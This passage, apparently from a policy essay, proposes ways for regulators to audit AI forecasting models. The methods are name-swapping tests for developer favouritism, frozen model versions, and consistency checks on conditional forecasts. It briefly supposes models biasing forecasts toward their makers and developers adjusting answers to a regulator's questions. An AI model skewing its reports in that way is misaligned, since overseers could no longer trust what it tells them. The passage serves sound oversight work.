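The companies that build the models also have a stake in many of the answers. A regulator could test for favouritism by asking models from several companies the same question, then swapping the companies' names in the question and checking whether the forecasts change. It should also use a fixed version of each model, so that a developer can't adjust the answers after learning what the regulator is asking.

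AI systems are least proven on the conditional questions that matter most for policy. Most questions in these comparisons are about whether something will happen within a few months, and they resolve regardless of what a regulator does. A good score on them doesn't show that a system can estimate what a safeguard would achieve. Systems that learn from past events may also confuse the effects of restrictions with the effects of the dangers that led governments to impose them.

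Regulators can at least check whether a system's conditional forecasts fit together. If it gives a 20% chance that a model will reach a tier and a 50% chance of a serious incident if the model does, it should give a 10% chance of both happening. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that models whose answers to related questions were more consistent tended to have better Brier scores. Regulators can run this check before the outcome is known, and they can run it for options that nobody chooses.

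Without the developer's private data, an AI system would also have to forecast from the same redacted reports as everyone else. In August 2026 it would have read that Anthropic's acceleration was below two, but not that the central estimate was just below two. A regulator with legal access could run a rival company's model on the unredacted evidence in a secure setting and publish only the probabilities. The developer would still have some control over those probabilities because it chooses which experiments to run and which results to record.
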